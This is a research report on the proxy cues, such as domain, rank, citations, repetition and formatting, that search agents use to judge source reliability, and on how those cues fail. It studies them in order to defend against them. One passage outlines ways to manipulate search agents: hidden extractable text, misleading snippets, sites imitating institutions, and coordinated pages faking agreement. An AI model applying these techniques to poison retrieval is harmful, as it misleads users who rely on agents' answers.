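# Proxy signals of source reliability in retrieval-augmented agents and how they fail

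## What makes a signal a good stand-in for reliability?

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads some of them and bases its answer on them. Examples include chatbots with web search and research tools that return reports with citations. Such an agent can rarely check whether a page is true. It cannot rerun a study or telephone an author, and it often searches because its training did not settle the question. So it judges the source by features it can observe, such as the domain name, the position in the search results, the links and citations the source has collected, and the number of other pages that agree. Each of these features is a proxy signal, or cue, because it stands in for checking the source's claims. The operator, the company or developer who configures the agent, relies on the same cues when writing its instructions or choosing which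 sites to permit.

A cue is useful to the extent that accurate pages carry it more often than inaccurate ones. This difference can disappear as the web changes, especially once someone makes money by adding the cue to inaccurate pages.

### One question, from search to citation

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as it answered 129 everyday questions, and archived everything the model saw. One question came from an infrequent traveler returning to the United States, who asked whether to use Mobile Passport Control (a free app) or Global Entry (a pre-approval scheme that costs $120 for five years).

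The agent began with three search queries that all contained the word "official", so it already had a preference about sources before it saw any results. Each query returned five results. All five for the first query came from US Customs and Border Protection sites, with the Mobile Passport Control page first and a Global Entry FAQ fifth. The agency runs both schemes.

For each result, the model received an identifier, the title, the URL, the publication date, the author and the text of the page. It was not given a rank number or the relevance score the search engine had computed, so only the order of the list indicated rank.

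Here the page text arrived with the search results, but many agents must first choose which pages to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common loop: the agent writes a query, looks over a ranked list of short snippets, opens the pages it selects, and then either answers or searches again. OpenAI's documentation lists the corresponding actions as searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. In these agents the title and snippet matter a great deal, because they are all that an unopened page contributes. By contrast, Microsoft's simplest web search mode has no selection step. The model forwards the user's question to the search tool and grounds its answer in the top-ranked sources, so rank alone determines which sources it uses.

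In the passport case, the agent then wrote an answer with citations. Selvam and Ghosh replayed the exchange several times, changing only the order of the two pages or the wording of the Global Entry page. The agent cited the Mobile Passport Control page five to seven times in every replay. It cited the Global Entry page once when the researchers moved it to first place and not at all when they left it in fifth.

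Position appears to matter less in the wider data than in that pair. Across all the questions, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5. When the researchers moved the same page up or down against a matched competitor, the higher position raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of cases it made no difference. These figures come from different sets of pages, so they can't be subtracted from one another, but they suggest that most of the gap between ranks reflects which pages search engines put first rather than the position itself.

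The citations are also an incomplete record of what the agent used. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites.

### Which cues the agent can observe

Wang and colleagues split the search process into four decisions: which pages qualify, how to rank them, what the agent sees before opening a page, and which text enters its context (the text the model reads when it answers). Each decision involves different cues.

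Operators use domain names at the start, to restrict the search to permitted sites or block others. OpenAI's tool accepts up to 100 domains on such a list, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* has a similar setting. Both companies tell developers to leave off the "http" or "https" prefix, so the filter matches only the domain name, regardless of whether the site uses encryption.

Links and popularity affect how search results are ranked, a step the model doesn't see. Scholarly search also uses citation counts. *AstaBench* (2025) describes a literature-search agent that judges each paper's relevance, then orders the results by a rule of thumb that also weighs citation count and publication date. Anyone who sees only the resulting order is therefore influenced by citation counts, whether or not they want to be.

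The agent next sees titles, URLs, snippets and dates. Once it opens a page, it also sees the author's name, the references and the writing style. It can check whether pages agree only when it has several results to compare.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list of visible parts to classify manipulation. An attacker can plant text that page-extraction software picks up but human visitors do not see. The snippet can contain a claim that the page does not. A site can imitate an institution. Several pages under one person's control can appear to agree independently, or cite one another in a chain. The paper also distinguishes retrieval from endorsement, because an agent may retrieve a manipulated page and still leave its claim out of the answer.

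Some cues that people use never reach the agent. The URL may begin with "https", but none of the six fields in the passport case contained the TLS certificate, which a browser uses to encrypt the connection and confirm which domain it has reached. Visual design is also lost. Selvam and Ghosh found headings in 93.2% of the result texts they archived, but the typography and layout were gone. *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information*, a review of studies on how people judge health pages, classed about a quarter of the indicators people use as design features.

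An agent also sees only the results that the search software passes on, which are fewer than the candidates the software processed (*Programmatic Search Agents*, 2026). If the software dropped a better page during ranking, the agent can't tell from the list. Anthropic's newer search tool further limits what the model sees by letting it write code that filters the results before it reads them.

Developers know that these cues are weak evidence. *Question's Gambit* (2026) includes instructions warning an agent that a high search score means only that a document's wording looks relevant, and that the agent must open the document to learn whether it contains the answer. This is good advice for finding an answer, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether that answer is true.

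### Accuracy, reliability, credibility and authority

Everyday speech runs these four words together, and much confusion about source quality comes from doing so.

*Accuracy* is whether a page's claims are true, judged against an independent standard. *Source reliability* is the share of a source's claims that are accurate on a given kind of question. *Credibility* is how believable a source seems to whoever is judging it. *Authority* is a source's standing or prominence.

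*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) uses a distinction from information science between credibility, which is a user's subjective assessment, and authority, which is a property of the source. It measures a website's authority by PageRank, a score based on the number and scores of the pages linking to it. In the paper's example, lifestyle blogs may claim in fluent prose that drinking water with meals harms digestion, while the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, says it doesn't. A reader who judges by the prose will find the blogs credible even though they have little authority.

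A page on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows the opposite combination. It used to state that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, which CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* describes as accurate. On 19 November 2025 (the date given in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*), the agency rewrote the page to state that the claim of no link was not based on evidence. The evidence had not changed. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics on more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, which found no link. The CDC later edited the page again, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support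 CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the disputed assertion was still there in July 2026.

The page is no longer accurate on this claim, but it kept its authority, at least in the sense of official standing, because the agency and domain are the same. Its credibility now varies by reader. Several doctors told CIDRAP News that they no longer trust the agency, while a reader who already suspected vaccines might trust it more than before. Reliability has to be judged across many claims. One false page worsens the CDC's record on vaccine questions but is much weaker evidence about its advice on other topics, such as food poisoning.

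OpenAI's documentation includes the CDC's domain in a sample list of permitted sites for a question about a diabetes drug. An agent using that list for a question about vaccines would have accepted the page both before and after the edit, which involved no forgery.

### How much a cue should move a judgement

The likelihood ratio puts a number on a cue's value. It is how much more often the cue appears on accurate pages than on inaccurate ones:

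likelihood ratio = (share of accurate pages with the cue) ÷ (share of inaccurate pages with the cue)

A ratio above 1 counts in a page's favour, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the cue carries no information. To use it, start from the odds that a page is accurate before looking at the cue and multiply:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 60 of 100 pages on some question are accurate, and a cue appears on 50% of the accurate pages and 25% of the inaccurate ones, then 30 accurate pages and 10 inaccurate ones carry the cue. A page with the cue therefore has a 75% chance of being accurate. Working with odds gives the same result. The cue is twice as common on accurate pages, so seeing it doubles the odds that a page is accurate from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

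If forgers add the cue to more inaccurate pages until half of those pages have it, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to 60%, the same as before checking for the cue. If they add it to even more, pages with the cue become less likely to be accurate than pages without it.

| Share of inaccurate pages with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a page with the cue is accurate | Chance that a page without it is accurate |
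|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.625 | 48% | 79% |

The accurate pages did not change between these rows. An agent that learned the ratio in the first row and never updated it would keep assigning 75% to pages that should now get 48%.

The example understates the problem in one respect, because the forgers only add the cue to existing pages. In practice they can also publish new ones. If they add 40 inaccurate pages, all with the cue, to the original 100, then only 43% of all pages are accurate, and only 37.5% of those with the cue. The new pages lower both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio.

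The probability that a page is accurate also depends on the starting odds. If only one page in ten is accurate, a cue with a ratio of 2 raises the probability from 10% to about 18%, so the page is still probably wrong. Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence, but multiplying their ratios is valid only if the cues are independent.

### Why the cost of faking decides

Whether forgers fake a cue depends on how hard it is to fake and how much they gain from it. Economists and biologists independently developed the underlying theory, costly signalling, in the 1970s. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability directly, and animals cannot see a rival's or a mate's health, so both rely on signals. A signal stays informative when it is much harder to send for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

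Let *g* be what a web page's publisher gains when agents use the page, *a* the cost of the cue to a publisher of accurate material, and *b* its cost to a publisher of inaccurate material. In the simplest case, where both publishers gain the same amount, the cue separates them as long as *a* < *g* < *b*, because only the publisher of accurate material gains more than the cue costs.

A cue is protected by the gap between *a*, the burden on a reliable source, and *b*, the burden on an unreliable one, not by a high price alone. If a cue costs everyone $500, it keeps out hobbyists, including accurate ones, and lets in anyone with a product to sell. Part of *b* can be a later penalty, such as losing a reputation built over decades, which would deter a newspaper but not a site whose owner plans to abandon it next month. The gain from faking a cue also varies by topic. There is more money to be made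 from influencing which supplement an agent recommends than which date it gives for a medieval battle, so the same cue could be sound evidence on the battle and worthless on the supplement. If a forger can spread one payment over a thousand pages, the price per page is also very low.

Chen and colleagues build a judgement of this kind into their experiments. They assume an attacker can publish pages, get them into the search results and easily make them look plausibly institutional, but cannot take over a real government or university domain or Wikipedia.

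Formatting is among the easiest signals to produce, since any publisher can add headings in a minute, whether or not the text is true. Selvam and Ghosh had a model rewrite pages in two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged about 2.7, but the total number of citations in the answer did not rise. It remained unclear whether structure helps a page get cited at all. Formatting a page for this purpose is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it.

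A cue can become less reliable as more agents rely on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. As more agents favour a cue on web pages, *g* rises. When *g* passes *b*, forging the cue becomes worthwhile, the cue spreads to inaccurate pages, and the likelihood ratio falls. So a ratio that researchers measured before agents used the cue is probably too high for agents that use it now.

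Making a cue hard to obtain protects it only against imitators. This didn't help in the CDC case, where the cue's rightful holder changed what it published.

It therefore helps to know what each cue measures before anyone interprets it, and who can change it. In *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, Fallis and Fricke (2002) count the other websites that link to a site and compare that number to the citation count of a journal article.

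| Cue | What it measures directly | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | The name under which someone publishes the page; for restricted endings such as .gov, also the holder's eligibility | The publisher, within the registry's rules |
| TLS certificate | Control of the domain at the time of issue | The site's owner, together with the authority that issues the certificate |
| Search rank | The search engine's estimate of how well a page fits the query, mixed with its other ranking factors | The search engine, under pressure from publishers who want to rise |
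| Links and PageRank | How many pages or sites link to the source and, for PageRank, how well linked those are | The owners of the linking sites, who may include the source's own publisher |
| Scholarly citation count | How many later works cite this one | The authors of later works, sometimes the same people |
| Agreement with other pages | How many of the retrieved pages make the same claim | Everyone who publishes on the question, and anyone who runs several sites |
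| Stated author, credentials and date | What the publisher chose to declare about the page's origin and age | The publisher |
| Structure, style and references | How the text is organised and which works it points to | The publisher |

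## Which signals do operators prescribe, and which do models follow?

Operators steer an agent's choice of sources with search filters, which remove pages before the model sees them, and with written instructions, which the model may or may not follow. Both methods depend on cues about reliability, because neither checks whether a page is true.

### Filters on domains and dates

Anthropic's web search tool accepts a list of permitted domains or a list of blocked ones, and returns an error if a request contains both. An entry can include a path, so an operator can permit only part of a site. OpenAI's tool admits every subdomain of a permitted domain, according to the reference documentation of LangChain, a company whose software connects models to such tools. The search tool of Perplexity, an AI search company, accepts up to 20 entries. An entry can be a whole top-level domain, such as .gov,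 according to the documentation of TanStack, a set of programming libraries.

A permit list excludes every site the operator hasn't approved, including newly registered forgeries, which a block list lets in until someone adds them. But a permit list also excludes every good page on unlisted sites and accepts every page on listed ones, so a list that included the CDC's site would have let in the agency's rewritten vaccine page.

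With Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, the developer sets the domain list before the model starts work. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes a tool that also lets the agent supply new lists of permitted and blocked domains, up to 100 in each, every time it searches. Administrators can still impose an overall permit list. Within that limit, what the model has learned about which sites to trust can determine which pages it sees.

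The filters may not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone else could not reproduce the fault, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs, so this is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

Dates are the other cue operators can filter on. AWS's tool accepts a start and an end date, and Perplexity's offers windows ranging from the past hour to the past year. Anthropic's tool has no date filter among its listed settings, but it gives the model a "page age" for each result, which Anthropic defines as the time the site was last updated.

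A recent date is useful when the answer changes over time, as with a price or the name of a minister. When the answer is stable, a recent date is only weak evidence of accuracy, and the publisher can renew it by editing the page. A filter for recent updates would have favoured the CDC's rewritten page over an older one that described the evidence correctly.

### Instructions about kinds of source

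Operators can instruct a model to use any cue it can see. The *Deep researcher* template, which 21st.dev publishes for developers to copy, includes an instruction to prefer primary sources, official documentation and peer-reviewed work over blog posts and aggregators (sites that collect other people's reporting). To use source type as a cue, the model has to infer it from the page's name, address and text.

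Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains why the company's engineers added advice on source quality to the instructions for the agents behind the Claude chatbot's research feature. Human testers had noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, which produce articles in bulk to attract search traffic, over better sources that ranked lower. The engineers report that the advice helped but give no figures.

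The agents had passed over better sources, including academic PDFs and personal blogs. The 21st.dev rule would lead the agent to the PDFs, but it ranks blog posts below official documents, so it might keep the agent away from the blogs. Without some further cue, a rule based on source type can't separate a specialist's personal blog from a content farm page when both are the same type.

Operators also build cues into the tests they use to decide whether an agent is ready. Anthropic had a language model grade each report, and one criterion was whether the agent had used primary sources over weaker secondary ones. Another, called factual accuracy, was whether the report's claims matched its sources, so a report that faithfully repeated a false primary source could do well on both. Where a test question had a clear answer, the grader could check the report's answer directly. This is a much better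 test, but it only works for questions that somebody has already settled.

Nimble, which sells research agents, acknowledges the same limit in its documentation, warning customers that its grades reflect the presence of citations and the type of source, "not truth". It also notes that aggregators receive high grades because the system classes them as news sources. A customer who wants the original announcement has to adjust the source settings.

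Some instructions concern the text of a page rather than its type. In its example prompts, Anthropic asks research agents to flag speculation about the future, marketing language and cherry-picked data, and to report these concerns along with the facts. Looking for these problems is closer to checking a claim than using a list of domains is, but it also depends on wording, which a publisher can easily change.

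It is harder to find out what operators of the large consumer chatbots tell their models about sources. Anthropic publishes the core instructions for its Claude apps, and the June 2026 version for Claude Fable 5 contains no ranking of source types (*Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026, a Russian-language page with the full text in English). In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking the next version, Fable 5.1, about a rule he could not find in the published text. The model replied that its core instructions were followed by further blocks, including guidelines for web search and citation, which Anthropic does not publish. The model could be wrong about its own instructions, but if it is right, outsiders cannot read the rules most relevant to how it treats sources.

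The published Fable 5.1 prompt names three outside websites, DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki, as places to send people who ask about illegal drugs. Willison searched the earlier published Claude prompts and found no other links to sites outside Anthropic's own. None of the three is a government agency, so a rule that always put official sources first would rank them low. Anthropic evidently judged particular sites for a particular topic. This rule is narrower, and probably sounder, than one about all government pages.

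xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given its chatbot Grok instructions that lower the standing of news organisations. The July 2025 prompt, which Willison quotes, told Grok 4 to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". xAI had already given Grok a similar instruction about the media before it released Grok 4, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported users' complaints about that earlier change. According to The Decoder, other versions of the prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream media or to avoid repeating official sources. An operator can evidently treat the same cue as a point in a source's favour or against it.

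The Decoder reports that Grok's logs contained explicit searches for Musk's views on questions such as abortion and US immigration policy, although its prompt did not mention them. xAI then added a line telling Grok to reason independently of anything Musk or the company had said. A further line, which Willison also quotes, told Grok not to trust third-party sources about its own identity. So an operator's instructions are a poor guide to which cues a model follows, and researchers have to measure that separately.

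### How models choose between conflicting sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source a model follows when the source is the only basis for choosing between two claims. They used 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and all are much weaker than the models in current search products.

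The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and altered one detail at a time, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model must pick one of the dates, and because she is fictional, its training data cannot supply the answer. With no sources attached, the models picked the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

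Schuster and colleagues then attached invented sources of four types. Sarah Kim's date of birth might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a newspaper, a named person or a social media user with a handle like @GrantedMortal7505. None of these sources had a reputation that a model could have learned.

They measured how far the labels moved the model's answer:

source preference = probability of answer A with the sources named − probability of answer A with no sources named

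"Preference" here means only the change in an answer's probability when sources are added. If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when table A has a government label and table B a social media label, its preference for the government source is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this change over all the pairs and showed every pair in both orders, because many of the models tend to pick the first answer, or the second, based on its position.

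All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Each model ranked the types consistently, so one that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government over individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both institutional types above both personal ones, but that number fell to nine when the researchers reworded the instruction.

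Every model also favoured more popular sources when the researchers added circulation figures to the newspapers and follower counts to the social media accounts. To check whether the models simply preferred large numbers, the researchers relabelled the newspaper figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference, though most models slightly favoured people with titles, older people and women.

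Models' stated source preferences often differ from the preferences they act on. The researchers asked models directly which source was more credible, such as a certain newspaper or a certain person, with no conflicting facts to resolve. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people when choosing between conflicting facts, but rated older people as more credible when asked directly.

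The difference between a model's stated source preferences and how it weighs sources when reading matters for tools like Amazon's, where an agent can write its own list of permitted domains. Writing the list is closer to answering a question about credibility than to weighing two pages, so a model could permit sites by one standard and then assess their content by another. An operator who asks a model to rate news outlets is also measuring its stated preferences, and will usually overestimate how much weight the model gives the source when reading.

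### What happens when a weak source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government source against social media support in three arrangements. Government was the most favoured source type and social media the least, so the government source should have won this comparison more easily than any other.

| Support for the social media claim | Different users | Copies of the table | Average change in source preference |
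|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim, whether or not a second user supported it. When a single table named two users, the models kept the government's claim. Repeating the text affected them strongly, while the number of people vouching for it had almost no effect. Sound judgment of evidence would reverse these weights, because a second witness can add information that a second copy can't.

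Repetition swayed most models even when the repeated claim had no source. They favored two copies of an unattributed table over one copy of an attributed table. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source label, so the labels still had some effect.

The researchers added an instruction to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This moved answers back towards the government source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original order. The operator rules described earlier could have the same limitation, since an instruction about sources can change a model's behaviour in the right direction without overcoming the influence of a textual feature such as repetition.

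Further training did better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained the copy on examples with repeated text to give the answers that the original gave without the repetition. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary source preferences where they were. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises the copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The training data contained only newspapers and named people, while the test used government and social media sources and different fictional entities. At test time the model also received a prompt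 to consider credibility.

| Comparison | Preference for government, before → after | Change caused by repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.55 points |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second, and in the first the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Subtracting one column from the other suggests that, after training, the government source would still lead a repeated claim with no source by roughly 12 points, but a repeated social media claim by only about 2.

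Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in their simple setting. Copies on the web are often cut or reworded, which makes them harder to detect, and it remains unknown whether the trained model would resist these altered copies. The method also preserves the original model's ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is good.

### Relevance, references and tone

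*Whose Facts Win?* put every claim in a plain table so that writing style could not influence the result. The earlier *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) instead isolated the effect of the text by giving models real web passages without their URLs, publication dates or page headings.

The researchers collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on each side. The set used for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages. The model was given one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to answer from those alone. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

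How closely a passage matched the question predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4, where the link was much weaker. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary did not predict it. The researchers then edited the passages to add scientific references, add information or make the tone more objective. These edits left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader. Adding one sentence that stated which question the passage was about raised the win rate substantially, though such a sentence contains no evidence.

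As in the later work, the models' self-reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. Wan and colleagues prompted the models to rate how convincing single passages were, and the ratings had little connection with the win rates.

These results come from older models (GPT-4, Claude Instant, Llama 2 and two others of that generation), and each saw only two short passages. They may still explain part of what Anthropic's testers saw in 2025. Content farms write pages to match common queries closely, so an agent that favors close matches will tend to choose them, even if search rank itself has no influence.

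Schuster and colleagues cite two later studies which found that models do respond to the source when they can see it. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai et al., 2025) found that political bias in the choice of outlets strongly affects which news articles models cite. *In Agents We Trust, But Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that agents have systematic preferences among sources of the same type in news, academic and shopping tasks.

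None of this shows how much a recent date influences a model. Wan and colleagues left dates out, although some of the conflicts in their data arose only because the passages were written at different times. One passage said the Florida panther's numbers were plummeting and another said the population was recovering, and each could have been right when it was written. Without dates, a model has no good way to choose between them. Dates could help it choose, but a publisher could also mislead it by updating the date on an old page.

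### Does a sensible ranking mean that models use sources well?

Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. This order is plausible, since a civil registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. But the study could not test whether the preference makes answers more accurate, because its facts were invented and neither date was true. It also doesn't establish how strong the preference should be, which matters for using sources well.

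How far a model should move toward a registry's date when a social media user gives a different one depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the registry is right 90% of the time and the user 60% of the time, they make mistakes independently, and exactly one of two equally likely dates is true. The chance that the registry is right and the user wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Given that they disagree, the probability that the registry's date is true is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. A model that started at 50% should move by 36 points. If the registry is badly kept and is also right only 60% of the time, the model should not move at all.

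Before its extra training, Gemma-3-4B moved by 3.4 points. The direction looks sensible for both registries, but the shift is much too small for the first and slightly too large for the second.

The same arithmetic shows how much models overweight repetition. If a second user, independent of the first and equally reliable, also contradicts the good registry, the chance that the registry is right falls from 86% to 80%. If the first user posts the claim again, the chance stays at 86%. The model should side with the registry in both cases, but every model in the experiment switched to the users' claim.

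The models gave more weight to invented sources with names like the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, although they had only the name to go on. In a separate check, they sorted invented sources into the right one of the four types 98% to 100% of the time. The circulation figures and follower counts were also just numbers typed next to a source. A forger can easily write all of these, so a model that applies its ranking to a page's description of itself favors anyone who writes the right description. The ranking helps only if something harder to fake, such as a restricted domain, confirms who the publisher is.

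Sometimes a model should decline to choose between two sources. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even with no sources attached and therefore no basis for an answer. The three OLMo-2 models gave it a probability of 1% or less. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4%, the highest of any model, but only 45.8% once the sources had names. The experiment asked for an immediate answer without reasoning, and a current agent that can reason and search again may well do better. Even so, a model can rank sources sensibly and still answer when it should say it doesn't know.

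Neither experiment tested cases where relevance and source type favor different sources. Wan and colleagues hid the source, and Schuster and colleagues made both tables equally relevant. But search agents often find a government page that covers the subject in general terms and a commercial page that answers the exact question. An agent could favor the government page whenever the two directly contradict each other and still take most of its claims from the commercial page, because the government page doesn't address the question.

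A fixed ranking would also be wrong for some topics even if nobody tried to exploit it. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 credibility experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that followed the usual order, which ranks institutions above individuals, would have chosen *Pravda*.

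## Do the cues people use to judge web pages predict accuracy?

Researchers have studied how people use surface cues to judge web pages since the late 1990s. Most asked which cues influence readers. A smaller group checked whether those cues correlate with accuracy, usually on health pages, because they could compare the pages with medical guidelines.

### What readers notice

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people to each assess two live websites on the same subject, drawn from 100 sites across ten subjects. The participants wrote 2,440 comments on what made a site believable or not, and the researchers sorted these by topic. A comment could count under more than one topic.

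| What the comment mentioned | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| How the site organised its information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| The company's motive | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Advertising | 13.8% |
| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

Visual design came up in 54.6% of comments on finance sites and 41.8% on health sites. In a parallel study, eight health experts and seven finance experts assessed the same sites in their own fields. They cared much less about appearance and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

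Counting comments is an imperfect way to measure influence, because a reader who trusts a site for its familiar name may not think to write that down. But self-reports from people who aren't looking at a site are worse. In a poll earlier in 2002, American internet users called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but almost nobody mentioned privacy policies when assessing real sites.

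Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, a short paper from 2003, explained this mismatch with a formula:

credibility impact = prominence × interpretation

A feature's prominence is how likely a reader is to notice it, and its interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the reader gives it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect. A poll question about privacy policies draws attention to them, so the answers measure only interpretation. Fogg used the same idea to explain why, in a 1999 experiment, typing errors damaged a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. These readers presumably read more closely and noticed more errors.

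Fogg called the theory preliminary, and researchers who don't measure both factors can attribute any surprising result to one or the other. The theory is still a helpful way to think about the models in *Whose Facts Win?*, which often reported stronger source preferences than they acted on. Sources are more prominent in a direct question about them than on a page of conflicting facts.

Surveys about reading habits have the same weakness. In *Health misinformation, digital health literacy, and attitudes toward science among university students*, 407 students reported how they evaluate health information. About 49% said they look for up-to-date content, 45% for information from health professionals and 26% for agreement with other websites. The nine criteria in the results did not include appearance, the cue that Fogg and colleagues' participants mentioned most.

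### The same text under four domain endings

On real websites, design and domain vary along with the content, so readers' comments can't isolate the effect of one cue. Walther, Wang and Loh (2004), in *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, therefore kept the text fixed. They made mock home pages about arthritis and depression and varied only the site's name (arthritis.com, .edu, .gov or .org) and whether the page carried advertisements for books about medicines. Each of 156 adults saw one of the 16 versions. Most were shoppers in a mall, and the rest were parents of university students.

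The participants then rated the page on several scales. The trustworthiness score is the sum of five ratings from 1 to 7, including how accurate and how factual the page seemed, so it can range from 5 to 35.

| Domain ending | Average trustworthiness without advertisements | With advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| .org | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| .com | 22.5 | 24.2 |
| .edu | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| .gov | 23.1 | 21.4 |

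No domain ending was consistently trusted more than the others. Advertisements lowered trust in the .org page by more than four points. They raised trust in the .com page slightly, but that difference could easily be chance. Walther and colleagues suggested that a commercial site without advertisers might look like one nobody thought worth investing in, but they didn't test this.

Each cell of the table is based on only 16 to 22 people, and the interaction between domain and advertising accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence for any ranking of domains, but it does show that readers can rate identical information differently because of the domain name above it.

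Walther and colleagues therefore advised publishers of health information to invest in a .org name if they could do without advertising, and people at universities to find an alternative to their .edu sites. A publisher who followed this advice might gain readers' trust without making the information more accurate.

Many readers may not notice a page's domain. Walther and colleagues describe an earlier study by Eysenbach and Köhler, whose participants said they would look for an institutional source and signs of recent updating. When the researchers watched them search, the participants did almost none of this. They spent a median of 37 seconds on a site, and later remembered which domain their information had come from only 23% of the time.

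### Two organisations of paediatricians

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, compared people who should be good at judging sources. They recorded ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates thinking aloud as they assessed live websites. The researchers repeatedly told participants that they could leave a site and search elsewhere whenever they liked.

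One task used two articles about bullying in schools. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against programmes that focus on any particular group of pupils, and didn't mention the evidence that gay and lesbian pupils are bullied more than others. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College took passages from his book out of context.

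Participants had up to five minutes per site. They scored two points for a correct and specific description of the organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two as equally trustworthy.

| Group | Score for the College's site | Score for the Academy's site | Average time before leaving the College's first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 32 seconds |
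| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 | 88 seconds |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 | 100 seconds |

The times cover only people who left the page, and two historians and nine students never did.

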